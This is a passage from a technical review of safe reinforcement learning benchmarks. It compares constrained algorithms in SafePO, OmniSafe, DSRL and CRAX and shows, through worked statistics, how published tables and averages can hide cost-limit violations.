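The experiment used SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), a library of 16 algorithms that Ji and colleagues released with the tasks. Their main table compares PPO, trained on reward alone, with eight constrained algorithms. Five are PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS. CPPO-PID is the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. RCPO combines a Lagrangian weight with the natural policy gradient, a forerunner of TRPO's update. CUP, like PCPO, first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit.

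Six of the 26 tasks are the velocity tasks with their current speed limits. The other 20 are navigation tasks: level 1 of Button, Circle, Goal and Push, each with Ant, Car, Doggo, Point and Racecar. The cost limit is always 25. According to SafePO's documentation page *Efficient Commands*, training lasts 10 million steps, or 100 million with Doggo.

The table gives each return as a fraction of PPO's on the same task and each cost as a multiple of the cost limit. In the Goal task with Point, for example, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 12.46 against PPO's 26.32, for a reward score of 0.47. Its cost was 37.62, for a cost score of 1.50. Offline benchmarks scale reward differently.

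Ji and colleagues base their results on ten evaluation runs "using over 3 seeds", which could mean three seeds or more than three. But if each seed contributed ten episodes, Ant's average costs on these navigation tasks suggest only two seeds, or training runs, per algorithm. An episode's cost is a whole number, so an average over 20 episodes is always a multiple of 0.05. All 36 of Ant's averages are multiples of 0.05, including 17.45 and 46.85. Averages over 30 episodes often would not be, as with CPO's 43.73 in the Button task with Car.

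### Velocity tasks: little room for improvement

PPO sped almost all the time with four of the six robots. On Ant, its cost was 38.33 times the limit, or about 958 speeding steps in 1,000. The constrained algorithms scored as follows (normalised reward / normalised cost):

| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 1.11 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
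| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.43 / 1.01 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| RCPO | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.90 | 0.49 / 0.15 |
| CPO | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.81 |
| PCPO | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.71 |
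| CUP | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| FOCOPS | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.93 | 0.47 / 1.30 | 0.50 / 0.16 |

On average over the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward. Most of the lost reward is unavoidable because the speed limits are set at half of a trained agent's top speed.

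The return from running at exactly the speed limit, calculated earlier, is a better reference point. The next table compares that return, before subtracting control costs, with the best return any constrained algorithm achieved within the cost limit. It omits CPPO-PID's implausible return of 3,337 on HalfCheetah.

| Robot | Return at the speed limit | Best return within the cost limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
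| Ant | 3,622 | 3,297 (CUP) | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,210 | 3,025 (PPO-Lagrangian) | 94% |
| Hopper | 1,740 | 1,716 (CUP) | 99% |
| Humanoid | 6,769 | 6,621 (CPPO-PID) | 98% |
| Swimmer | 228 | 109 (CPPO-PID) | 48% |
| Walker2d | 3,342 | 3,210 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 96% |

On five of the six robots, at least one algorithm from 2023 or earlier already came close to the highest return possible within the speed limit. A new algorithm can still learn faster or more reliably, but it can hardly achieve a much higher final return on these five. Swimmer is the exception, although its normalised scores don't show this. CPPO-PID's 0.91 looks nearly perfect only because it is measured relative to PPO, which swam slowly.

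### Where the text and the table disagree

Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, and that the differences in reward were negligible. Their table contradicts both statements. Four of the 48 costs exceed the limit: TRPO-Lagrangian's on Humanoid (2.38) and, barely, on HalfCheetah (1.01), and those of FOCOPS (1.30) and PPO-Lagrangian (1.11) on Swimmer.

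The cost limit applies to each task separately, so a low cost with the Ant does not offset a cost above the limit with the Humanoid. The first statement is true if one instead averages each algorithm's cost over all six robots, though TRPO-Lagrangian then passes narrowly, at 0.98.

Averaging also makes the rewards look more alike. Seven of the eight algorithms have an average normalised reward between 0.53 and 0.61, and PCPO averages 0.45. The gaps are much larger on individual robots. Rewards range from 0.47 to 0.91 on Swimmer, from 0.25 to 0.48 on HalfCheetah and from 0.27 to 0.51 on Walker2d. CPPO-PID has the highest average but ties for last on Walker2d.

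PCPO had lower average costs than CPO on the navigation tasks, but on the velocity tasks the two averages were practically the same, at about 0.49 times the limit. Ji and colleagues' smaller claim, that PCPO had lower average costs in both groups of tasks, is therefore also wrong.

### Navigation tasks: more than half of the scores break the limit

On the navigation tasks, 87 of the 160 costs exceed the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable algorithm, meeting it on 14 of 20 tasks, followed by CUP with 11. RCPO and FOCOPS met it on only seven. The type of task also mattered:

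| Task | Scores within the cost limit | Highest normalised reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 13 of 40 | 0.10 |
| Circle | 8 of 40 | 0.86 |
| Goal | 25 of 40 | 1.19 |
| Push | 27 of 40 | 5.30 |

Button was the hardest task in practice. No agent that met the cost limit earned more than a tenth of PPO's reward, and with Racecar none of the eight algorithms met the limit. In other tasks, some agents with low costs also achieved little. In the Push task with Ant, seven algorithms had a cost of zero, but none earned more than a third of PPO's return, which was only 0.46.

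Ji and colleagues link the unstable results in navigation to the randomness of the tasks. Random layouts plausibly make Button and Goal harder, but randomness cannot fully explain the results, because the circle task has the most breaches and its boundaries never move. A more likely cause in the circle task is that the best safe path runs right along a boundary the agent cannot sense.

SafePO's documentation describes CPO's costs during training as more stable than those of Lagrangian methods but more often above the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's costs swing widely but are lower overall. If the limit is 25, for example, a cost that stays at 27 is stable but always above the limit, while one that swings between 5 and 40 may meet it on average.

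Ji and colleagues also found that CPPO-PID spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, and concluded that PID control improves safety. In the final tests, CPPO-PID never broke the limit on the velocity tasks, which supports their conclusion. But it broke the limit 11 times on the navigation tasks, compared with six times for PPO-Lagrangian.

*Case Study*, a page in the documentation of OmniSafe, a second library from the same research group, also compares training costs. It compares algorithms partly by their worst violations over five seeds, and reports that PID control markedly reduces these violations. However, the plots exclude all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This removes some of the extremes the page is meant to compare, and makes algorithms that fail rarely but badly look better than they are.

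### When constrained agents earn more than PPO

The four constrained algorithms that far outscored PPO in level 1 of the circle task with Point also did so with Car, with returns between 1.6 and 1.7 times PPO's. All four exceeded the cost limit, but PPO's cost was far higher than theirs, at more than eight times the limit with both robots.

The more difficult level 2, which Ji and colleagues report in an appendix, rules out that explanation. PPO had a return of about 54 with Point at both levels. The constrained algorithms had these results:

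| Algorithm | Level 1: return | Level 1: cost | Level 2: return | Level 2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 93.8 | 52.2 | 83.7 | 45.3 |
| CPO | 92.1 | 43.5 | 85.2 | 21.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 90.9 | 33.8 | 82.6 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | 90.7 | 35.5 | 83.4 | 7.4 |
| PCPO | 72.8 | 56.5 | 79.2 | 22.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47.0 | 23.3 | 41.6 | 19.9 |
| FOCOPS | 46.1 | 22.4 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| CUP | 45.0 | 15.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 |

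At level 2, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and PCPO all met the limit and still earned about one and a half times as much reward as PPO. With the wall positions assumed earlier, the best safe path yields about 77% of the full reward at a given speed, so CPO's agent must have moved about twice as fast as PPO's.

The returns fall into two groups, and the split seems to depend on how the algorithms update the policy. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and PCPO all compute trust-region or natural-gradient steps. PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP take many small gradient steps on each batch of data, and all had much lower returns. CPPO-PID is an exception, because it updates its policy like PPO but belongs to the higher-return group. An unconstrained TRPO agent would help to settle whether the update method explains the split, but the comparison does not include one.

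Using PPO as the reference can make an agent look better than it is, because PPO's own return is weak. At level 2, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit but earned half as much as CPO, which met the same limit. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 76% of PPO's, so a comparison with PPO alone would suggest that it lost only about a quarter of the achievable reward.

Push has a similar problem. With Point, RCPO's score of 5.30 corresponds to a return of 4.35, against 0.82 for PPO. Dividing by 0.82 turns modest differences in return into large differences in score. If Safety-Gymnasium kept OpenAI's default bonus of 1 for each success, PPO averaged less than one completed push per episode.

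### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO against older implementations. For CPO, they used Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI released with Safety Gym, and RL-Safety-Algorithms, Gronauer's library. The results on the velocity tasks were (normalised reward / normalised cost):

| Robot | SafePO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Safety Starter Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 1.09 | 0.31 / 0.93 |
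| HalfCheetah | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.97 | 0.30 / 1.13 |
| Hopper | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.93 |
| Humanoid | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.19 |
| Swimmer | 0.51 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 0.39 / 0.81 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.44 / 1.85 |

On Humanoid, the choice of library mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. CPO scored 0.71, 0.36 or 0.05 depending on the library, while the eight algorithms in SafePO all scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The score of 0.05 corresponds to a return of about 456, which a Humanoid collects by staying upright for roughly 90 steps and then falling, so it has little to do with speed limits. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also scored only 0.07 and 0.05 in Safety Starter Agents, so CPO's low score is probably due to the library or its settings rather than to the algorithm.

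SafePO was not always the better implementation. On the velocity tasks, the original FOCOPS code had a higher average reward than SafePO's version (0.60 against 0.55) and a lower average cost. It also met the cost limit on Swimmer, which SafePO's version did not. However, the original code exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, by up to a factor of six.

Ji and colleagues summarize each implementation by dividing its average reward by its average cost, which gives 0.52 for SafePO's FOCOPS and 0.39 for the original. This ratio conflicts with the objective of a CMDP because it keeps rising as an agent's cost falls further below the limit. An agent with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1 would score 1.0, while one with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.9 would score only 0.78, even though both are safe and the second is far better at the task.

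Small choices in the code can have large effects. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use the optimiser Adam to update the weight on cost, with a step size of 0.035. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which modifies OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, points out that Adam's first step is the same size however large the violation. The first update therefore raises the weight by the same amount whether a runner speeds on 950 steps or on 30. Under the simple update rule, the increase would be 185 times as large for the runner that speeds on 950.

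Gronauer had found that Adam makes TRPO-Lagrangian's cost swing more widely. Consistent with this, his library's version met the limit on Humanoid (0.79) while SafePO's exceeded it (2.38), with almost the same reward. But on Walker2d, Gronauer's version exceeded the limit (1.34) and SafePO's met it (0.77), so the optimiser alone does not explain the differences. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on their settings. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress that the results depend crucially on the weight.

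Different implementations can also give similar results. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in OmniSafe and in their own code, with ten seeds and 2 million steps each. Both programs reached a return close to 3,000, with costs fluctuating around 25, even though they differ in network size, in how they simulate contact with the ground and in how they keep motor commands within bounds. OmniSafe took about 1.9 million steps to get there and the other program about 1 million, so a comparison after 1 million steps would have shown a difference that later disappeared.

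### OmniSafe's benchmark

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* now offers fuller results than the 2023 paper, covering 16 constrained algorithms on the six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks (Goal and Button). Each run lasts 10 million steps, the cost limit is again 25, and the published script uses five seeds. The overall pattern is the same as in 2023. Only five of the 96 average costs on the velocity tasks exceed the limit, compared with 75 of 128 on the navigation tasks.

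The two sets of results overlap, however, so this is not an independent replication. The PPO costs in SafePO's normalised velocity table match OmniSafe's exactly, including 958 for Ant, where SafePO's own detailed table gives 944. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid is 59.85 in one set of results and 59.56 in the other. Costs on this task vary so much that two separate experiments would be unlikely to agree this closely.

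OmniSafe adds standard deviations, which change how some averages should be read. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid is 59.56 ± 117.37. Because cost cannot be negative, a standard deviation nearly twice the mean implies a few very high values. For example, four runs with a cost of about 1 and a fifth with a cost of about 294 would produce this mean and standard deviation. The algorithm would then be very safe in most runs and very unsafe in one, and the score of 2.38 would not accurately describe any of the runs.

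CPPO-PID's return on Walker2d is 2,183 ± 1,301, a spread that also suggests some runs went well and others failed. Its return on HalfCheetah is 2,838 ± 399, well below the implausible 3,337 in the 2023 table.

The standard deviations apparently measure the spread over individual episodes instead of over runs. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be at most about 2.2 times their mean, but one algorithm in OmniSafe's table has a cost of 12.36 ± 43.39, a ratio of 3.5, which is possible only with at least 13 values. Dividing these standard deviations by the square root of five would therefore not give a valid standard error for the average over seeds.

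The best navigation results come from two algorithms that end an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. One or the other had the highest return of all 16 constrained algorithms on six of the eight navigation tasks, and neither ever exceeded the limit on average. But on several tasks their cost was 25.00 ± 0.00, so every test episode reached the limit. Such an agent meets the limit because the simulator stops it, and may break the rule as often per step as an agent with a much higher cost. The method suits a robot that can safely switch off, but not a drone in flight.

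The same tables show how much the unconstrained reference can vary. On Swimmer, PPO had a return of 113 in OmniSafe, 38 in the library Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3. With the Stable-Baselines3 return as the reference, CPPO-PID's return of 109 would give a normalised reward of 0.40 instead of 0.91.

Neither library has changed much since 2023. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* dates OmniSafe's latest release, version 0.5.0, to May 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last update of SafePO's code to March 2024. Researchers still use both. *CSPO* implements all its methods in OmniSafe, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) keeps SafePO's default settings but lowers the cost limit from 25 to 0 because it aims to avoid violations almost entirely.

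Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to complex, safety-critical applications in the real world, and they leave tests on physical robots to future work. Later tests on real robots by As and colleagues showed that this doubt was justified. Ji and colleagues also note that their tasks cover only some kinds of constraint and omit those that arise when people work alongside AI systems.

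## Learning the same tasks from recorded data

The agents in all these comparisons learned by trial and error, and broke the rule many times in simulation before they learned to keep it. In offline safe learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which include the state, action, reward and cost of every step. It cannot act until someone tests the finished policy. This suits tasks where experimenting would be dangerous, if suitable data already exist.

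The main difficulty is judging actions that the data do not contain. If a drone's records show only gentle turns, the agent has to estimate the cost of a sharp turn without trying one. Underestimating the cost leads to an unsafe policy, and overestimating it leads to an overly cautious one. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Lagrangian methods have an additional problem because their update compares the measured episode cost with the limit, and offline training produces no new episodes to measure.

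### The DSRL datasets

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the collection that most of this research now uses. It has 38 datasets with more than 75,000 episodes. Eight cover the circle and run tasks of Bullet-Safety-Gym, and five cover the velocity tasks for every robot except Humanoid. The rest come from Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and circle tasks and from MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

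To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and several Lagrangian methods, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so the agents' episodes ranged from cautious to reckless. They then pooled the episodes and discarded many with almost the same return and cost as others. The CarCircle dataset has 1,450 episodes and the DroneCircle dataset 1,923, with costs of up to 100 in both.

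These datasets contain many good examples, because many of the episodes come from agents that were learning to obey a limit. An operator's logs from a real robot might contain far fewer. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that plain imitation can work well with these datasets. One variant of its method takes the recorded episodes with a cost of 10 or less and imitates the fifth of them with the highest returns. Averaged over the eight Bullet tasks, this variant had a higher return than the full method, though its cost came close to the limit of 10.

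A policy trained only on safe examples can still be unsafe. Haroon and Fleming (*Certified Safety Curation*, 2026) trained a policy to imitate only Swimmer episodes that met a cost limit of 20. Its average cost was 37, which they attribute to imitation errors.

### Reward relative to the data

DSRL divides episode cost by the limit, as Safety-Gymnasium's comparison does, but it scales reward by the recorded returns:

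normalised reward = (J_R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The episode with the highest return may have broken the limit, so a safe agent cannot always reach a reward of 1. An agent whose return exceeds R_max scores above 1.

The same running speed can therefore get very different scores online and offline. In Safety-Gymnasium's comparison, the HalfCheetah agent with a return of 3,025 scored only 0.44 relative to PPO. In DSRL, a policy that imitates all the HalfCheetah data scores 0.97, and when Haroon and Fleming trained such a policy, its return was 2,596. The offline score is higher because the data come from constrained agents, which never ran as fast as PPO.

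### One average over three limits

Liu and colleagues test each algorithm with cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 in the Bullet and driving tasks, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium. For each limit, they train with three seeds and test every policy for 20 episodes. The published score is the average over the nine runs, and an agent counts as safe if its average normalised cost is below 1.

The aim is to reward algorithms that can adapt to different limits. But a low cost relative to a loose limit can now offset a violation of a strict one, as two invented policies for a Bullet task show:

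| Cost limit | Normalised cost of a policy that always costs 15 | Normalised cost of a policy that costs 29 under the strictest limit and 0 otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.90 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.97 |

Both policies count as safe. The first does not depend on the limit, and any such policy passes if its cost is below about 17. The second has a cost almost three times the strictest limit.

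This happens in the published results too. Imitating all the data ignores the cost limit, so the resulting policy should have about the same cost whether the limit is 20, 40 or 80. On Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with Point, at level 1, this method has an average normalised cost of 0.95 and counts as safe. If its cost is the same under all three limits, that average corresponds to a cost of about 33, well above the strictest limit. Haroon and Fleming measured a similar cost, 37, for their own imitation of the same data.

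The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a more sophisticated example, is a sequence model that takes a desired return and cost as inputs, so a single network can be used for every cost limit. In Liu and colleagues' results, it narrowly passes on CarCircle (0.95) and DroneCircle (0.98). *Monotone Viability Learning* reports later tests with a single limit of 10, in which CDT failed both tasks (1.20 and 1.56).

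Some 2026 papers, including *Beyond Hard Constraints*, still average results over three limits, three seeds and 20 episodes. Others have switched to a single strict limit, which makes the cost score easier to interpret but no longer tests whether an algorithm can adapt to different limits.

### CarCircle and DroneCircle in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report results on both tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces O3SRL, which adapts the Lagrangian idea to recorded data. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a target return and cost, as CDT does, but first estimates from the data which targets are achievable. *Monotone Viability Learning* imitates good episodes and checks each action with a network that predicts whether the robot can stay safe afterwards. If an action fails the check,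 the method considers ten candidates and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, an algorithm that estimates which states still allow a robot to avoid every future violation. FOCAL learns to earn more reward in those states and to reduce violations in all others.

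| Method | Cost limit | Seeds | Test episodes per seed | CarCircle: reward / cost | DroneCircle: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| GAS | Average over 10, 20 and 30 | 5 | 10 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.96 |
| Monotone Viability Learning | 10 | 3 | 20 | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.05 |
| FOCAL | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.00 |

Every method counts as safe on both tasks. FOCAL did best under the strictest limit, with no measured violations. Both tasks have 300-step episodes in DSRL, so a limit of 5 steps lets the robot spend 1.7% of its time out of bounds. Gronauer's original versions allowed 5%.

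GAS had the highest return on DroneCircle, but it had a looser cost limit and used nearly all of it. Its cost was 0.96 ± 0.27, so some of the averaged results must have exceeded their limit. GAS also divides the return by R_max without first subtracting R_min. If recorded returns ranged from 100 to 500, a return of 350 would score 0.70 on this scale and 0.63 on DSRL's.

Under limits of 70, 80 and 90, GAS earned 0.87 on both tasks. Those limits hardly restrict the drone, since a DroneCircle agent that Chemingui and colleagues trained without any penalty had a cost of about 91.

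Small differences between the other three methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. All four papers use FISOR, an older algorithm, as a baseline. Its DroneCircle reward is 0.48 in both papers that use a limit of 5 but 0.60 in *Monotone Viability Learning*. FISOR tries to avoid all violations whatever the limit, so this difference of 0.12 probably comes from training or testing. It is larger than the difference of 0.07 between FOCAL (0.54) and *Monotone Viability Learning* (0.47).

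### How O3SRL chooses its penalty

O3SRL subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. A conventional offline Lagrangian method must estimate the current policy's cost from the data each time it updates the weight, and errors in those estimates can build up. O3SRL avoids this by choosing among five fixed weights between 0 and 5.

After every ten training updates, O3SRL draws a new penalty weight at random, with some weights more likely to be drawn than others. It raises the probability of weights that give the policy a low estimated value after the penalty. If the policy exceeds the limit, those are the large weights, so the penalty tends to rise. If the policy is well within the limit, small weights become more likely.

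Chemingui and colleagues also trained DroneCircle agents with each weight held constant. The second-largest weight gave a reward of 0.47 and no cost, which is close to O3SRL's reward of 0.49 and cost of 0.23. O3SRL's practical advantage is that nobody needs to test policies in the simulator to find a suitable weight.

### One unsafe run behind a safe average

Chemingui and colleagues report that O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to meet the limit on all eight Bullet tasks. That claim depends on DroneRun, where O3SRL's normalised cost was 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds. The table marks this result as safe because the average is below 1.

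The paper describes the ± as the standard deviation over three seeds, with 20 test episodes for each. Take it to be the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs, and call the three runs' average costs a, b and c. Their sum is 3 × 0.68 = 2.04. The standard deviation gives the sum of their squares:

a² + b² + c² = 2 × 1.18² + 3 × 0.68² = 4.17

The square of their sum is almost the same:

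(a + b + c)² = 2.04² = 4.16

If the three runs had costs a, b and c, the square of their sum equals the sum of their squares plus 2(ab + bc + ca). Here that last term must be zero, apart from rounding. Since costs cannot be negative, each product must be about zero, which is possible only if two of the runs had almost no cost. The three costs were therefore close to 2.04, 0 and 0.

One run in three thus had twice the permitted cost, or an average of about 10 unsafe steps per episode instead of 5.

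Other readings of the ± fit less well. If Chemingui and colleagues had divided by three instead of two, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 0.96. A standard deviation over all 60 episodes could be 1.18 for many different patterns of cost, but matching the maximum for three runs would be an odd coincidence. In the same table, two rival algorithms have BallCircle costs of 10.19 ± 17.65 and 1.11 ± 1.92, and both standard deviations are also 1.73 times the mean.

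That number is √3. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean can be at most √n for n runs, which is why the maximum was 2.2 for OmniSafe's five runs. The ratio reaches √n only when all but one of the runs have no cost. With three seeds, a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the mean therefore indicates that a single run produced nearly all the cost.

The rule reveals similar cases in the results of Keswani and colleagues, who state that their ± is the standard deviation across three training runs. LSPC, one of their baselines, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a cost of 0.62 ± 1.07 on the Swimmer velocity task and 0.45 ± 0.78 on Hopper. Both averages count as safe, but each includes one run above the limit, at about 1.9 times the permitted cost on Swimmer and 1.35 times on Hopper. FOCAL's cost of 0.65 ± 1.10 on level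 2 of the Goal task with Car implies a run at about 1.9 times the limit.

These results don't show how often O3SRL fails on DroneRun. One of the three runs was bad, so the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

### From three seeds to six

Chemingui and colleagues repeated the experiment with six seeds to check that their results were stable. The normalised costs on four of the tasks were:

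| Task | Three seeds | Six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 0.74 ± 0.67 |
| DroneCircle | 0.23 ± 0.34 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| BallCircle | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.25 |
| CarCircle | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.10 |

They conclude that O3SRL is stable, which is mostly right for reward. Seven of the eight average rewards changed by 0.05 or less, while AntRun's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. The average costs stayed below 1 on every task, but DroneCircle's fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value and BallCircle's more than quadrupled.

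Neither change affects whether O3SRL is safe on those tasks. The means and standard deviations imply that every DroneCircle and BallCircle run met the limit in both experiments, and the BallCircle increase is only one extra unsafe step per episode. The changes do show that three runs give a poor estimate of a small cost. The spread across three runs can also be misleading, since BallCircle's standard deviation rose from 0.07 to 0.25.

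On DroneRun, at least one of the six runs must have broken the limit, even though the standard deviation is smaller. If all six costs had been between 0 and the limit of 1, the sum of their squares could not have exceeded their sum, which is 6 × 0.74 = 4.44. The standard deviation would then have been at most √((4.44 − 6 × 0.74²)/5) = 0.48, below the reported 0.67. By the same reasoning, the worst run's cost was at least 1.2 times the limit.

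The two columns are also inconsistent with the paper's description of them. Chemingui and colleagues write that the six seeds include the original three, but on DroneCircle the six costs add up to about 0.12, while the original three add up to 0.69. No run has a negative cost, so adding runs cannot reduce the total. CarCircle has the same problem, with totals of 0.24 for six seeds and 0.33 for three.

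DroneRun's totals are compatible, but its standard deviations are not. If the six runs included costs of 2.04, 0 and 0, the other three would have to add up to 2.40, and the standard deviation of all six would be at least 0.74.

Unless the table contains errors, Chemingui and colleagues must have retrained or retested at least some of the original seeds and obtained different costs. Even with the same seed, software updates and small differences in the order of calculations on a graphics processor can change the outcome of training. If so, the six-seed results are better understood as a partly separate experiment than as the first experiment with three more runs. In both experiments, O3SRL's average cost on DroneRun met the limit, but at least one run exceeded it.

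## CRAX: the same kinds of task with up to twenty seeds

Results from three or six seeds depend a lot on chance, but researchers often stop there because each run takes hours. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven released in June 2026, shortens the runs by simulating thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for such hardware, and runs at 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak speed. On an arm-reaching task, PPO runs at 621,000 steps per second, so a run of 500 million steps takes about 13 minutes. The same run would take 7 to 28 hours at the 5,000 to 20,000 steps per second that Safety-Gymnasium reached on another task.

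### Tasks and levels

The velocity task uses five of Safety-Gymnasium's six robots, leaving out Swimmer, and has three levels with these speed limits in metres per second:

| Level | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Tomilin and colleagues describe the levels as 100%, 75% and 50% of a baseline, which they take to be the speed of an unconstrained agent. But the Level 1 limits are Safety-Gymnasium's current limits rounded to two decimals, and those are already half of a PPO agent's top speed. Level 3 therefore allows about a quarter of that speed, rather than the half they describe.

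The cost is 1 per speeding step by default. CRAX also offers a hinge cost, max(0, v − τ), where v is the speed and τ the speed limit. Under the hinge cost at Level 1, HalfCheetah incurs a cost of 2.79 per step at 6 metres per second and 0.09 at 3.3.

The circle task keeps Safety-Gymnasium's target radius of 1.5 and, apart from a scaling factor, its reward formula. Level 1 has boundaries at x = ±1.125 and no hazards. Level 2 encloses the robot in a square with sides at ±1.05 and adds one hazard. Level 3 shrinks the square to ±0.975 and adds a second hazard.

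Goal, Button and Push also descend from Safety-Gymnasium, but Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made them harder, so scores on them are not comparable with earlier ones. The cost in Goal is also no longer a count of unsafe steps. Each step of contact with a solid hazard adds 3 to the cost by default, so nine such steps exceed a limit of 25.

Four other tasks have no counterpart in the suites described so far. In Height, a humanoid must crouch to stay below a ceiling. In Pathway, a walking robot must avoid stepping on marked patches of ground. In Reach, a two-jointed arm must avoid hazards on its way to a target. In Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground.

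### Humanoid Velocity

The main experiment compares PPO with seven constrained methods on eight combinations of robot and task. Training lasts 500 million steps, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. Four of the constrained methods are already familiar: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS, and the approach of Sootla and colleagues, here called PPO-Sauté. A fifth subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1. P3O adds a penalty only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and raises the penalty's weight while it stays above. CRPO improves reward while cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not, so it needs no weight.

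No method was best on every task. On Humanoid Velocity, the results were (return / cost):

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,376 / 1,153 | 5,966 / 1,245 | 2,583 / 607 |
| Fixed penalty | 2,221 / 1.0 | 1,542 / 0.4 | 887 / 1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,594 / 13.9 | 844 / 14.5 |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 / 14.3 | 1,259 / 9.0 | 903 / 4.2 |
| PPO-Sauté | 2,867 / 481 | 1,372 / 267 | 972 / 221 |
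| P3O | 1,626 / 19.3 | 1,786 / 18.1 | 856 / 19.7 |
| FOCOPS | 228 / 3.1 | 120 / 3.3 | 79 / 4.5 |
| CRPO | 2,824 / 29.0 | 2,953 / 30.0 | 2,846 / 36.3 |

PPO ignores cost, and the levels differ only in speed limit, so PPO's return should be the same at all three levels. Yet it is more than twice as high at Level 2 as at Level 3. The difference must come from chance or from something unreported that varied between the runs.

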